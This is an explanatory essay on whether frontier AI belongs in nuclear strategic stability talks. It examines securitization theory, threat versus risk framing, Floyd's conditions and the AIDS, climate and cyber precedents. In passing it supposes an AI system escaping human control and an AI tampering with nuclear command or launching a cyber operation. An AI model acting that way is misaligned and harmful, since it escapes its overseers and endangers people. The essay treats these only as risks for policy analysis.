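# The securitization objection to treating frontier AI as a strategic stability issue

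## The dispute and the two arguments in outline

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, rather than AI built for a single weapon or task. In strategic stability talks, nuclear-armed states try to keep their rivalry from ending in war. Some governments and analysts want to bring frontier AI into those talks. Their critics draw on securitization theory, which studies how people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. These critics expect such talks to give militaries control of frontier AI, increase secrecy and speed up the race to build it. Defenders of the idea reply that states already treat frontier AI as a security matter, and that keeping it out of security talks protects nobody and leaves the race unmanaged.

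### Frontier AI and AI in nuclear command

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, uses "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models (large models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses) that could have dangerous capabilities. The term covers the best large language models from companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, but not a program that guides a missile, however good, because it does only one job. The models that count as frontier AI change from month to month.

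AI's generality makes it an awkward subject for arms control. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reports a common complaint that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Missile negotiations cover things that only armed forces own, whereas frontier models are commercial products, mostly from private firms, that armed forces also buy.

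AI inside nuclear command systems is a separate and much less contested subject. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* remarks that it would be hard to find a reasonable person who wanted otherwise. Even so, the wording took more than a year to negotiate, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because the nuclear states have not settled what it requires of them in practice. Military AI in general is a somewhat larger subject. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) urged Trump and Xi to discuss it, in the hope of finding measures that prevent accidents without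 setting unrealistic limits on military technology.

Few people object to nuclear diplomats discussing who or what may launch a missile. The dispute is over whether their talks should also cover general-purpose AI models, including how capable the models are becoming and what a government should do when one causes damage abroad. The two subjects overlap, since an army can build a general-purpose model into a command system, but most proposals fall fairly clearly under one or the other.

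### Strategic stability, narrow and wide

In the narrow sense, two rivals enjoy strategic stability when neither has much incentive to strike first in a crisis or to build up its arms. These two conditions are usually called crisis stability and arms-race stability (Cameron 2025). In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) explains the reasoning, which goes back to a 1960 book by the economist Thomas Schelling. If one side's missiles can destroy the other's before launch, striking first brings a real advantage. Because both sides know this, in a bad enough crisis a government that does not want war may still fire, for fear that the other is about to. Acton attributes arms racing to the same fear over a longer period. A state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack may raise their alert level within hours, move them within months, and build more of them over years. Acton defines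 a deterrence relationship as stable if neither side sees a reason to change its force posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

Talks in this tradition are largely about hardware. In a June 1990 joint statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), Washington and Moscow pledged to seek agreements that would remove incentives for a nuclear first strike. They singled out missiles that carry several warheads. Such a missile is a tempting target because one incoming warhead can destroy many, which also gives its owner a reason to launch it before it is destroyed. The two governments also promised measures against nuclear war arising from accident, miscalculation, terrorism or "unexpected technological breakthrough". The idea that new technology has some place in these talks therefore arose well before frontier AI.

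Participants in strategic stability talks tend to come from defense ministries and the arms control departments of foreign ministries. For decades the main talks were between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The United States and China also held talks on nuclear risk until July 2024, when China broke them off over American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) meet as the P5. All of these, like the UN Security Council, are security forums, meaning standing or occasional meetings whose mandate is military or international security.

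Some of the interest in a joint agenda for AI and nuclear weapons comes from people whose first concern is nuclear weapons. Little of the nuclear arms control system was working in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on February 5 with no successor, and the NPT's five-yearly review conference closed in May without agreement on an outcome document. A project paper from Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from these failures and proposes using the diplomatic momentum created by worry about AI to revive nuclear arms control, which has lost its own. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) likewise presents an exchange of views on AI as a possible first step toward a strategic stability dialogue.

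The American and Chinese presidents have meanwhile given the phrase a far wider meaning. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Chinese foreign ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) sets out Beijing's understanding of this as cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences and an expectation of peace. Wang also tied it to respect for each side's "core interests". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which like the briefing does not mention AI, uses the phrase in part of one bullet point, then lists new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and the reopening of China's market to American beef.

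Rust (2026), in *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*, contrasts this "broader and more abstract concept" with the traditional nuclear one and hopes it might help prepare for nuclear talks later. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, finds that the two governments understand even the broader concept differently, since Washington wants economic calm and Beijing wants political caution, above all on Taiwan. Acton was already complaining in 2013 that governments used the term "strategic stability" without defining it, and cited Edward Warner, an American negotiator who had counted three senses. The broadest of these, a world in which states enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations, is close to what Wang described.

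Trump and Xi repeated the formula in Washington in September, according to *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. This time AI came into it. Xinhua's commentary *Turning vision into action for China-U.S. constructive strategic stability* (2026) moves straight from trade to AI as a field where the two countries should cooperate and keep talking. The White House also announced a channel for AI incidents, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

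"Putting AI on the agenda" can therefore mean two different things. On the narrow reading, officials with an arms control mandate would discuss frontier AI for its effect on the incentives to strike or to arm. This would plainly cover a model able to disrupt a nuclear command network, but it would cover a model that merely made a rival richer only through a long chain of reasoning. On the wide reading, AI is one more issue to manage in the relationship between states, alongside trade in goods such as soybeans and aircraft, and it may be handled outside any security forum by officials who have nothing to do with weapons.

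Actual proposals can mix the two. In January 2022 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, told reporters that "strategic stability goes beyond nuclear" and asked the P5 to discuss outer space, missile defense and "even AI" (The Japan Times, 2022). This is a broad agenda for a forum with few members and a nuclear history. The securitization objection concerns proposals like this one, which would bring AI into a security forum.

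### The objection

Written out in full, the objection has five premises:

1. Placing frontier AI on a strategic stability agenda securitizes it, or deepens whatever securitization has already happened.
2. Control over frontier AI then passes to militaries and security agencies.
3. Secrecy around it grows.
4. The race to build it accelerates.
5. These costs exceed anything the talks could gain.

If all five hold, states should keep frontier AI off such agendas and deal with it somewhere else.

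Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* makes nearly the whole case. On secrecy, Leicht argues that a government can dismiss outside experts by telling them they have not seen the real capabilities, and can take decisions about risks and benefits away from the public by declaring them matters of national security. On racing, Leicht fears that government involvement turns a commercial contest into a military one, in which developers cut corners on safety. Leicht also thinks securitization is irreversible, because once officials have classified the information and firms have grown used to defense contracts, nobody can easily reverse either change. This bears on premise 5, since a harm that governments cannot undo should weigh more heavily than a reversible one.

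Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) make a more academic version of the objection in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They analyzed 25 texts from American government bodies, technical organizations and the press, and distinguished two ways of talking about AI as a danger. Threat framing names an adversary and justifies exceptional measures, including secrecy. Risk framing describes possible harms and calls for precaution and routine management. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect states that treat AI as a national security matter to militarize it and put more resources into the race, and they recommend managing its risks through ordinary policy as far as possible.

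These two sources use "securitization" in slightly different senses, and the difference affects how much support each premise needs. Leicht counts AI as more securitized whenever decisions about it move from civilian and commercial circles into the national security world. In that sense, premise 2 is true almost by definition, but premise 1 needs evidence that a diplomatic agenda moves any decisions at all. For Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, discourse alone can securitize an issue, when a persuasive speaker presents it as a threat to survival. That makes premise 1 easier to believe, but premise 2 then becomes a claim about what governments do afterwards and needs its own evidence.

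Critics of the AI industry add support, mostly for premise 4 and the loss of ordinary regulation that comes with it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that equating AI leadership with national security turns policy choices that have several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) complains that talk of an arms race with China has become an excuse for abandoning well-tested safety frameworks. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* explicitly names securitization as the means of promoting the race story. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes how this works in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

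Most of this concerns domestic politics: who regulates AI companies, who funds them, and what lobbyists can get through Congress. Leicht objects to the gradual shift of AI development toward the Pentagon. Extending that objection to diplomatic talks requires premise 1.

Two other doubts about such talks are easy to confuse with the securitization objection. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) distrusts China, which it says favors international arms control on AI while building up military and technological power for aims opposed to American ones. Someone who worries about losing to a rival may be content to see AI securitized. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that adding AI to existing nuclear forums could tie it to unrelated disputes, much as Russia has refused arms control talks because of the war in Ukraine. This concern is about the talks failing, whereas the securitization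 objection would apply even if they went smoothly.

### The reply

The reply has three steps:

- (a) States already treat frontier AI as a security matter.
- (b) Discussing it in a security forum therefore adds little harm.
- (c) Such discussion reduces dangers that silence leaves alone.

A prominent source for (a) is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call AI pivotal for national security and describe a form of deterrence in which great powers threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects. They regard this deterrence as the default condition, something to maintain more than to invent. If they are right, frontier AI was already a military subject before any diplomat raised it at an arms control meeting.

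The case for (c) comes mainly from arms control and security specialists. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports on a group of American and Chinese experts who warn of an AI system tampering with nuclear command or starting a military cyber operation. The targeted government might have only minutes to judge whether its rival had ordered an attack. This is Schelling's problem again, except that an AI system's actions set off the fear. The usual remedy is a confidence-building measure, a mostly voluntary step such as a hotline or a notification, which reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to. Chatham House makes the more modest suggestion that one government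 share its assessment of a particular AI system and the other comment on it or correct it.

Kimball goes further, arguing that governments can no longer treat the dangers of AI and of nuclear war as separate problems. Staying silent would leave the current AI races alone. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an agreement to restrain the second.

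Step (b) is unstated. The move from (a) to (c) depends on it, but it does not follow from (a) alone, because something already partly securitized can become more so. Premise 1 includes the words "or deepens" so that the objector can grant (a) and still say that another security forum makes matters worse. Leicht does not grant (a), and argued a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared that the United States had not securitized AI very far and that people who call the process inevitable are helping to bring it about.

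## What securitization theory claims

The term "securitization" comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. In the 1980s and early 1990s, many of their colleagues wanted to extend security from armies and borders to welfare, migration and the environment. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) argues that these colleagues had kept two bad assumptions from the tradition they were criticizing: that security exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better.

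### Security as a speech act

Wæver's alternative borrows from the philosophy of language. Some utterances do something as well as describe something. Saying "I promise", for example, is itself making a promise. Wæver treats talk of security as this kind of utterance, called a speech act. A state representative who presents a development as a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it. Hansen (2011) points out in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* that the speaker need not use the word "security", so long as the claim has this form.

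The claim gets its force from war. War tests whether a state will survive as a sovereign unit. If the state fails, its plans for schools and pensions no longer matter, so the test comes before every other question and justifies the greatest possible effort. Wæver argues that people can apply the same sequence of challenge, defense and escalation to nonmilitary subjects. His argument appeals to critics of an AI race because, on this account, a government that accepts AI as a test of national survival also accepts a reason to sacrifice almost anything to outdo its rival.

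### One sentence taken apart

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in the 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. To see how its parts fit together, suppose a defense minister tells parliament, "If our rival builds superhuman AI before we do, this country will lose its independence, so the army must take over our AI laboratories now."

The minister is the securitizing actor, the person who declares that something is in mortal danger. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), such actors usually hold positions of authority, which makes their audience more likely to believe them. The government would not call in the army if an anonymous blogger made the same statement.

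The referent object is the thing the speaker says needs protection, in this case the country's independence. It must have a legitimate claim to survive. In practice states nearly always have such a claim, though the 1998 book also allows for industries, religious communities and even single species. An AI company that asked for troops to defend its market share would probably fail, and would have a better chance if it argued that the nation's lead in AI was at risk.

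The existential threat in the sentence is a rival with superhuman AI, and the rival matters as much as the technology. A scientist who warned that humanity might lose control of such a system, whoever built it, would be describing another threat to another referent object. (Scholars use the term macrosecuritization for securitization on that scale.)

Parliament is the audience. Until it agrees, the minister has made only a securitizing move, which fails if parliament votes the proposal down. The army's takeover is the extraordinary measure, since governments do not ordinarily put private laboratories under military command. Milder policies are harder to classify. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider a rule requiring developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. They count it as ordinary politics because drug and aircraft makers face similar rules.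 They think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above some capability level would probably require securitization first.

The audience has caused the theory's users the most trouble. Critics have long complained that the 1998 book offers no clear test for who belongs to the audience or when it has accepted a claim. McDonald's *Securitization and the Construction of Security* argues that the framework focuses too narrowly on dominant speakers and the moment at which they speak. *WMD, WMD, WMD* traces part of the difficulty to an inconsistency in the book, which treats securitization both as an act that a speaker performs in saying something, as with a promise, and as a two-stage process in which an actor argues and an audience then becomes convinced. These accounts are inconsistent because convincing people is an effect of speech that no speaker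 can guarantee.

Theorists have offered at least two solutions. Vuori keeps to Wæver's original reading and argues that it can take account of context while still holding speakers responsible for what they say. Rita Floyd, a British security theorist, prefers to look at behavior. She argues that securitization has happened if the relevant officials change what they do and justify the change by the threat, whether or not anyone can identify an audience.

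This is a practical question for AI diplomacy. Suppose the five NPT nuclear powers put frontier AI on their agenda. The audience might be the delegates, their legislatures or the general public. A delegate can also agree to an agenda item without believing that AI threatens anyone's survival. An objector who relies on audience acceptance may end up arguing over the wording of a communiqué. Under Floyd's approach, the objector can at least look for officials who start to treat AI differently after the meeting and cite the threat as their reason.

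### From ordinary politics to emergency and back

The 1998 book places every public issue on a scale from non-politicized to politicized to securitized. The state leaves a non-politicized issue alone, and the public does not debate it. A politicized issue is part of public policy, so governments must make decisions about it and spend money on it. A securitized issue has moved beyond the established rules. Language models were more or less non-politicized when only researchers used them. Disputes over copyright, privacy and jobs then politicized them, and the minister's takeover would securitize them. A single technology can be at several points on the scale at once. For example, a legislature may argue about children and chatbots in the usual way while a defense ministry classifies its work on the same models.

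The scale assumes a normal politics to depart from. Hansen reports Nicole Jackson's objection that this makes the theory hard to apply to authoritarian states. If the objection holds, the theory would be of limited use for talks that include China or Russia. A partial answer is that Wæver took the clearest example of the security speech act from communist Eastern Europe, where regimes tied "order" to their own survival and could treat almost any contact with the West as a danger. So even one-party states treat some matters as emergencies and others as routine, though outsiders may struggle to tell them apart.

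Desecuritization moves an issue back down the scale, "out of emergency mode and into the normal bargaining process" of politics, in the words of the 1998 book. Hansen would rather keep the word for a move into open politics. An issue that leaves the security sphere and drops out of public debate altogether has become depoliticized. On that view, removing frontier AI from a strategic stability agenda is not enough to desecuritize it. Somebody also has to take it up in a forum where people can debate it, so the objector's advice to deal with AI "somewhere else" requires such a forum.

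Wæver generally prefers desecuritization, partly because he distrusts those in power. Elites decide what counts as a security problem, so they can use the label to take control of an issue, and Wæver doubts that anyone can reliably stop them from doing so for selfish ends. Hansen adds that securitization brings a right to withhold information. The public may therefore never learn what it would need to know to demand that the decision be reversed.

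Wæver's discussion of the environment gives further reasons, several of them borrowed from other writers, and most carry over to AI surprisingly well:

- Security is traditionally a contest between opposing wills, whereas pollution is mostly unintentional. The same is true of an AI accident.
- Talk of security calls up a centralized response by the state, often with military and intelligence agencies in charge. Richard Moss thought this was the wrong way to handle most environmental problems. Governments would likewise find much of the relevant knowledge about AI in private companies.
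- Security thinking divides the world into "us" and "them", which draws attention away from harm that a country does to itself. A government preoccupied with a rival's laboratories may neglect its own.
- Security is defensive, and protects existing arrangements whether or not they deserve it.

Buzan suggested treating the environment as part of the economy, where producers and tax officials could build its costs into their accounts. For AI, the equivalent would be liability rules, product testing and insurance. These would do little about a model that a foreign army had already deployed.

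The third source of Wæver's preference is the détente of the 1970s and 1980s, when Western governments tried to relax relations with the Soviet bloc. They reassured the Eastern regimes that their borders were safe, which removed some of the regimes' excuses for repression. Wæver describes the aim as turning threats into challenges, which governments could meet by ordinary means. Much of this bargaining took place around the Helsinki Accords of 1975, which came out of a Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, so the model case of desecuritization relied on a security forum. Helsinki is a poor comparison for an arms control meeting of two or five participants, because it had 35 and also covered trade and human rights. Still, an objector who relies on Wæver cannot assume that governments desecuritize a subject only by keeping it out of security forums.

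Copenhagen theory's preference for desecuritization is not absolute. Hansen quotes Wæver's view that some scenarios are worrying enough that "responsibility will entail securitisation in order to block the worst". Someone who believed that frontier AI could kill most of humanity could accept all of the theory and still want to securitize AI.

### Securitization without a speech

A second group of scholars, usually called the Paris School, thinks the Copenhagen account overemphasizes dramatic announcements. Croft's *European non-traditional security theory* names Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans as the main proponents of what it calls insecuritization theory. In their view, much of securitization happens through the office routines of police officers, border guards, intelligence analysts and their contractors, who build databases, draw up risk profiles and decide whom to watch. A population or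 a technology becomes a security matter through these routines, even if no minister has declared an emergency.

On this view, a working group could securitize frontier AI even if no politician called AI an existential threat and no parliament voted. For example, two defense ministries might set up a technical panel on AI incidents. Its members would need security clearances, which would exclude most university researchers. The panel would ask laboratories for test results and classify them because they were filed with military assessments. Within a few years, anyone who wanted to work seriously on AI incidents would need a clearance too.

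Hansen answers in Copenhagen terms that such routines sometimes rest on an earlier decision that the public has accepted so often that nobody needs to repeat it. Where there was no such decision, critics can publicize the practice, and the responsible politicians must then defend or curtail it. This works better for border checks, which travelers can see, than for a panel few people know exists.

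The Paris account makes premise 1 of the objection much easier to defend, because the objector no longer has to find a speech or an audience. But an agenda item then proves very little by itself, and the evidence has to come from membership rules, classification practices and budgets. Defenders of talks can also use this account. If officials securitize AI through daily work inside their own ministries, they will continue to do so whether or not diplomats mention AI, which supports step (a) of the reply.

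### Threat framing and risk framing

A danger can become a political issue without anyone being cast as an enemy. In 2012, Olaf Corry proposed that much of what scholars called securitization, particularly of climate change, followed a different logic, which Corry named "riskification". Mark Rhinard and colleagues developed the distinction in 2024, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted their scheme to study American statements about AI. The table below follows that adaptation and uses invented sentences as examples.

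| | Threat framing | Risk framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Something will directly harm a valued object and may destroy it | Certain conditions could lead to harm to an object that people can govern | The object is something to measure, adjust and adapt |
| Political demand | Defend the object against an outside danger | Govern the object better and make it more resilient | Get the most benefit by trading one good against another |
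| Effect | Justifies exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Justifies precaution, including safety margins | Justifies compromises with other goals |
| AI example | "Our rival will use AI to subdue us unless we get there first." | "A capable model could help someone make a pathogen, so developers should test for this before release." | "Longer testing delays useful products, and the two have to be balanced." |

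In practice, the two approaches differ mostly in how long the measures last and whom they are for. An emergency ends, at least in principle, when the defenders have beaten the threat, but risk management continues because nobody expects to remove the risk completely. In Corry's account, planners replace the emergency with long-term policy and include social and economic aims alongside security. This may not fully reassure civil liberties groups, since a permanent precaution can be more intrusive than a short emergency.

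Real statements do not always fit one column. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence declaration that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It uses the word "risk" and names no adversary. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells nevertheless classify it as threat framing because it names an existential danger, calls for urgent action and puts AI beside nuclear war. That reading is defensible, but it means that a text can count as threat framing without pointing at an enemy, the practice that most worries critics of the AI race.

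The distinction also shows that the objection may use "securitization" in two senses. If risk framing counts as a mild form of securitization, premise 1 is quite likely true, because almost any discussion of AI among arms control officials will mention danger. But premises 2 to 4 describe military control, secrecy and racing, which the scheme associates with threat framing. An objector cannot use the mild sense to establish premise 1 and the severe sense to establish the other three. The objector has to show that talks about strategic stability tend to produce threat framing in particular, or turn risk framing into it.

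### What kind of objection the theory supports

Calling a threat constructed describes how people came to treat it as a threat, and leaves open whether the danger is real. Critical Legal Thinking compares the surveillance and wars that followed the September 11, 2001 attacks with the response to road accidents, which societies accept as a fact of life even though they kill far more people each year than terrorism. Both dangers kill people, but societies chose to respond to them differently. Similarly, a critic who shows that companies and officials have built up AI as a danger to the nation has not shown that the danger is small.

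The step from description to advice is more contentious, and Hansen surveys the long argument about it. Huysmans sees the preference for desecuritization as technical and managerial, with no real ethical basis, and others find the concept underdeveloped. Hansen replies that the concept has been political from the start, since Wæver devised it to find room for dissidents and social movements in Eastern Europe. Some critics reject the preference itself. Critical Legal Thinking notes that they consider the climate crisis so dire that governments ought to securitize it to raise the resources it needs. People who fear advanced AI could make the same argument.

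Wæver offers no rule for deciding such cases. On Hansen's reading, he thinks each political situation is unique and requires a choice for whose consequences the chooser is responsible, and he distrusts any universal list of good and bad securitizations. This position is respectable in ethics and gives governments good reasons to be wary of security language, but it doesn't settle what they should do about frontier AI. The securitization objection therefore needs other grounds for premise 5, that the harms of the talks outweigh the benefits.

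### Floyd's conditions for just securitization

Floyd has tried to supply the missing rule in *The Morality of Security* (2019) by adapting just war theory, which covers when a state may go to war, how it may fight and how it should stop. Floyd applies the same questions to exceptional security measures and sets five conditions for beginning them.

Floyd's first requirement is an objective existential threat, whereas the Copenhagen School sets aside the question of whether threats are real. Frontier AI presents several candidates. A model that helped a terrorist group start a lethal pandemic would clearly be grave enough, as would a system that escaped human control, and the dispute in both cases is about probability. A rival's lead in AI is a weaker candidate, because it threatens a country's existence only if the rival is able and willing to use the lead for that purpose.

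The referent object must also deserve protection, which for Floyd depends on whether it serves basic human needs. Humanity meets this test, and so does a tolerably decent state. A regime that starves its own citizens would not be justified in securitizing AI to preserve itself. National primacy in technology would qualify only if people's basic needs depended on it.

Those who securitize must sincerely intend to protect what they say they are protecting. Defense contractors, AI companies and officials seeking larger budgets all have an interest in public alarm. Mixed motives are hard to detect from outside, so this condition may be more useful for identifying whom to suspect than for deciding particular cases.

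The last two conditions for beginning securitization are that the expected good must outweigh the expected harm, and that securitization must have a better chance of success than the alternatives. These conditions come closest to the objection, because premises 2 to 4 are in effect a list of expected harms and premise 5 is a judgment that they are too large. Floyd's framework adds the comparison with alternatives. A government would have no justification for emergency powers if ordinary regulation could keep dangerous models away from terrorists. The case for stronger measures would improve if the danger could come from countries where the government's regulations don't apply.

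Once exceptional measures are under way, they must aim only at the threat and respect certain human rights, and the government must withdraw them when the threat has passed. The last requirement is hard to meet for AI. Models keep improving, so officials can always say that the danger has changed rather than passed. Leicht's doubts about reversing classification and defense contracts also apply here.

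Floyd's conditions would permit some securitization of frontier AI but forbid much of what its advocates want. An emergency order to contain a model that could design pathogens might well satisfy all of them. A military takeover of laboratories to stay ahead of a competitor would probably fail the conditions on the threat, the alternatives or both. A hotline for AI incidents, or an hour's discussion at a meeting of nuclear diplomats, is not an exceptional measure, so the conditions give no reason to forbid it unless it makes something like the takeover more likely.

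## Whether discussing a subject in a security forum securitizes it

Premise 1 of the objection holds that putting frontier AI on a strategic stability agenda securitizes it. For this to be true, discussion among nuclear diplomats would have to lead much of the way to measures such as a military takeover of AI laboratories. Governments have taken civilian subjects to security forums before, and three of them (AIDS, climate change and information security) have been there long enough to give some idea of what happens next.

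### From an agenda item to an emergency measure

Premise 1 can conflate four events: a government puts a subject on an agenda, a speaker describes the subject as a threat to something's survival, an audience accepts that description, and a government does something the ordinary rules would not have allowed. The Copenhagen School calls the second event a securitizing move.

The Security Council's first meeting on AI got no further than the second event. The United Kingdom called it for July 18, 2023, under the standing item "Maintenance of international peace and security". Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work, predicted no outcome in its *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023). Speakers expressed plenty of alarm, according to the official record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). Secretary-General António Guterres repeated warnings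 from AI's own creators about catastrophic and existential risks. Russia's delegate called attempts to connect AI in general with threats to peace "somewhat artificial". The meeting ended without any decision on AI.

An objector can fairly answer that one meeting proves little, because the four events may be years apart. A first discussion makes a second one easier to arrange. Ministries then hire people to prepare for it, and those people have a reason to keep the subject on the agenda. The older cases are a better test of this slower process.

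### HIV/AIDS

In July 2000 the UN Security Council (2000) adopted resolution 1308, its first on a disease. The Council stressed that the AIDS pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". This cautious wording names no adversary, so it is closer to risk framing than threat framing. The practical part was even narrower, and the UN library's catalogue entry for *Resolution 1308 (2000)* describes it as a resolution on training peacekeepers in HIV prevention.

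In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), the international relations scholar Stefan Elbe weighed the effects of describing AIDS as a security issue. Elbe thought this language could bring attention and money to international AIDS programs. But Elbe also argued that it moves the response away from civil society and toward military and intelligence organizations, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. It also makes help depend on narrow national interest and lets governments put their soldiers and elites first when distributing AIDS funding. Elbe concluded that securitization theory could not settle whether the gains were worth these dangers.

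In 2003 President George W. Bush announced a $15 billion AIDS program, mostly for African countries. The State Department coordinated it, and the Pentagon played a small part, mainly working with foreign armed forces. It is hard to say how much the security argument contributed to the program, because religious groups and AIDS activists had campaigned for it on humanitarian grounds.

Resolution 1308 gives some support to Elbe's worry about soldiers coming first, since much of its practical content concerned peacekeepers. But the Council's attention to peacekeepers did not turn AIDS into a military subject. When the Council adopted a follow-up resolution in 2011, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said that people had once seen uniformed personnel as a risk to civilians but now saw them as part of prevention, treatment and care, according to a United Nations account of the meeting. By then armies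 had taken on some health work, but health ministries and aid agencies still ran the response.

AIDS is a poor guide to frontier AI in one important respect, because no government wanted an epidemic and so the Council's attention gave none a reason to compete. But a government that hears diplomats describe frontier AI as dangerously powerful may conclude that it should have more of it.

### Climate change

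Critics objected to describing the environment in security terms well before the Council took up the subject. The political scientist Daniel Deudney made the argument in the journal *Millennium* in 1990 and in a shorter article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991. He argued against American politicians and researchers who wanted to count environmental damage as a threat to national security. Their ideas were already affecting budgets, since Congress had just adopted a $200 million proposal to use military facilities for environmental monitoring.

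Deudney granted that talk of national security creates urgency, but doubted that the urgency would last. He argued that a mobilized public soon loses patience and that governments in a hurry choose badly, as the US government did with its synthetic fuels program during the energy crisis of the 1970s. Before Wæver, he doubted that militaries should lead the response, because repairing the environment depends on how ordinary people build houses, farm land and get rid of waste. He also shared Wæver's later concern about us-against-them thinking, which might lead Americans to resent deforestation in Brazil more than their own. He considered wars over resources unlikely, but feared they would become more likely if the national security mindset spread.

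Some of the drift that worried Deudney did occur. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, lists several offices for environment and security that the Clinton administration created in the 1990s, including one in the Defense Department. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* summarizes the view of another skeptic, Marc Levy, that the American response to ozone depletion in the late 1980s may have worked so well partly because people saw it as a public health and chemical hazard problem. A security alarm might have drawn more attention to the cost of acting. The case shows that governments can deal with a global danger without security language, though a single case cannot show that such language would have spoiled the response.

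The Security Council has discussed climate change occasionally since 2007. PBS's *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security* reports that the Council has also mentioned the destabilizing effects of warming in resolutions on particular places, including Iraq and several African countries. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed the first resolution devoted to climate and security. The Crisis Group, which studies armed conflict, called the text relatively modest. It would have improved the UN's analysis of how climate change affects unstable countries already on the Council's agenda, and requested a report within two years. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, saw the resolution's main purpose as the symbolic one of putting the subject firmly on the agenda. The dispute was therefore almost entirely about the first of the four events. Twelve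 of the fifteen members voted in favor, India voted against, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution.

Opposing a resolution on climate-related security risk, China's ambassador said the UN Security Council should avoid securitizing climate issues. This resembles the objection to putting AI in security talks, but the resolution's opponents said little about military involvement, and their dispute with the sponsors was mostly about who would decide and who would pay. The UN's report, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*, reports China's worry that rich countries would find new excuses to neglect their responsibilities. India did not want to give responsibility to a body that neither works by consensus nor reflects the interests of developing countries. Before the vote, China, India and Russia had made a similar complaint in letters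 described by Security Council Report (2021), contrasting the Council's limited participation with the broad membership of the UN climate convention.

Militaries did not gain control of climate policy after the Security Council first debated climate change in 2007. Governments negotiated the Paris Agreement under the UN climate convention eight years later, and civilian ministries do most of the work of implementing it. Armed forces have studied flooding at their bases and unrest abroad, which is roughly the right role for them.

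This is weaker evidence against premise 1 than it looks, because Russia's veto denied the Council a general mandate on climate, and nobody knows how the Council would have used one. Climate change was also well established under the 1992 convention before the Council took it up. Frontier AI has no comparable institution. The General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI only in 2025, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). An AI working group in a security forum would therefore face less competition from civilian institutions than a climate group did. And as with AIDS, no country expected more climate change to give it an advantage over its rivals.

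### Information security

In 1998 Russia proposed a resolution on information technology and international security in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The Assembly adopted it without a vote. Russia warned of information weapons and wanted international principles to restrain them. Western governments suspected that Russia hoped to constrain countries with better technology, and that treating "information" as a security matter would give governments an excuse for censorship. The United States voted against the committee's annual resolution on the subject from 2005 to 2008.

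Most of the talks took place in small groups of government experts, from 15 to 25 countries at a time. The first group ended in 2005 without agreement. In 2013 a later group accepted that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to what states do online. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary peacetime norms, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure or attacking the emergency teams that protect its networks. The next group broke down in 2017. Since 2019 working groups open to all UN members have continued the discussion, and governments now have a directory of officials to contact during a cyber incident. At the Council's first AI meeting, Brazil credited the current working group with gradually building common understandings in difficult political circumstances.

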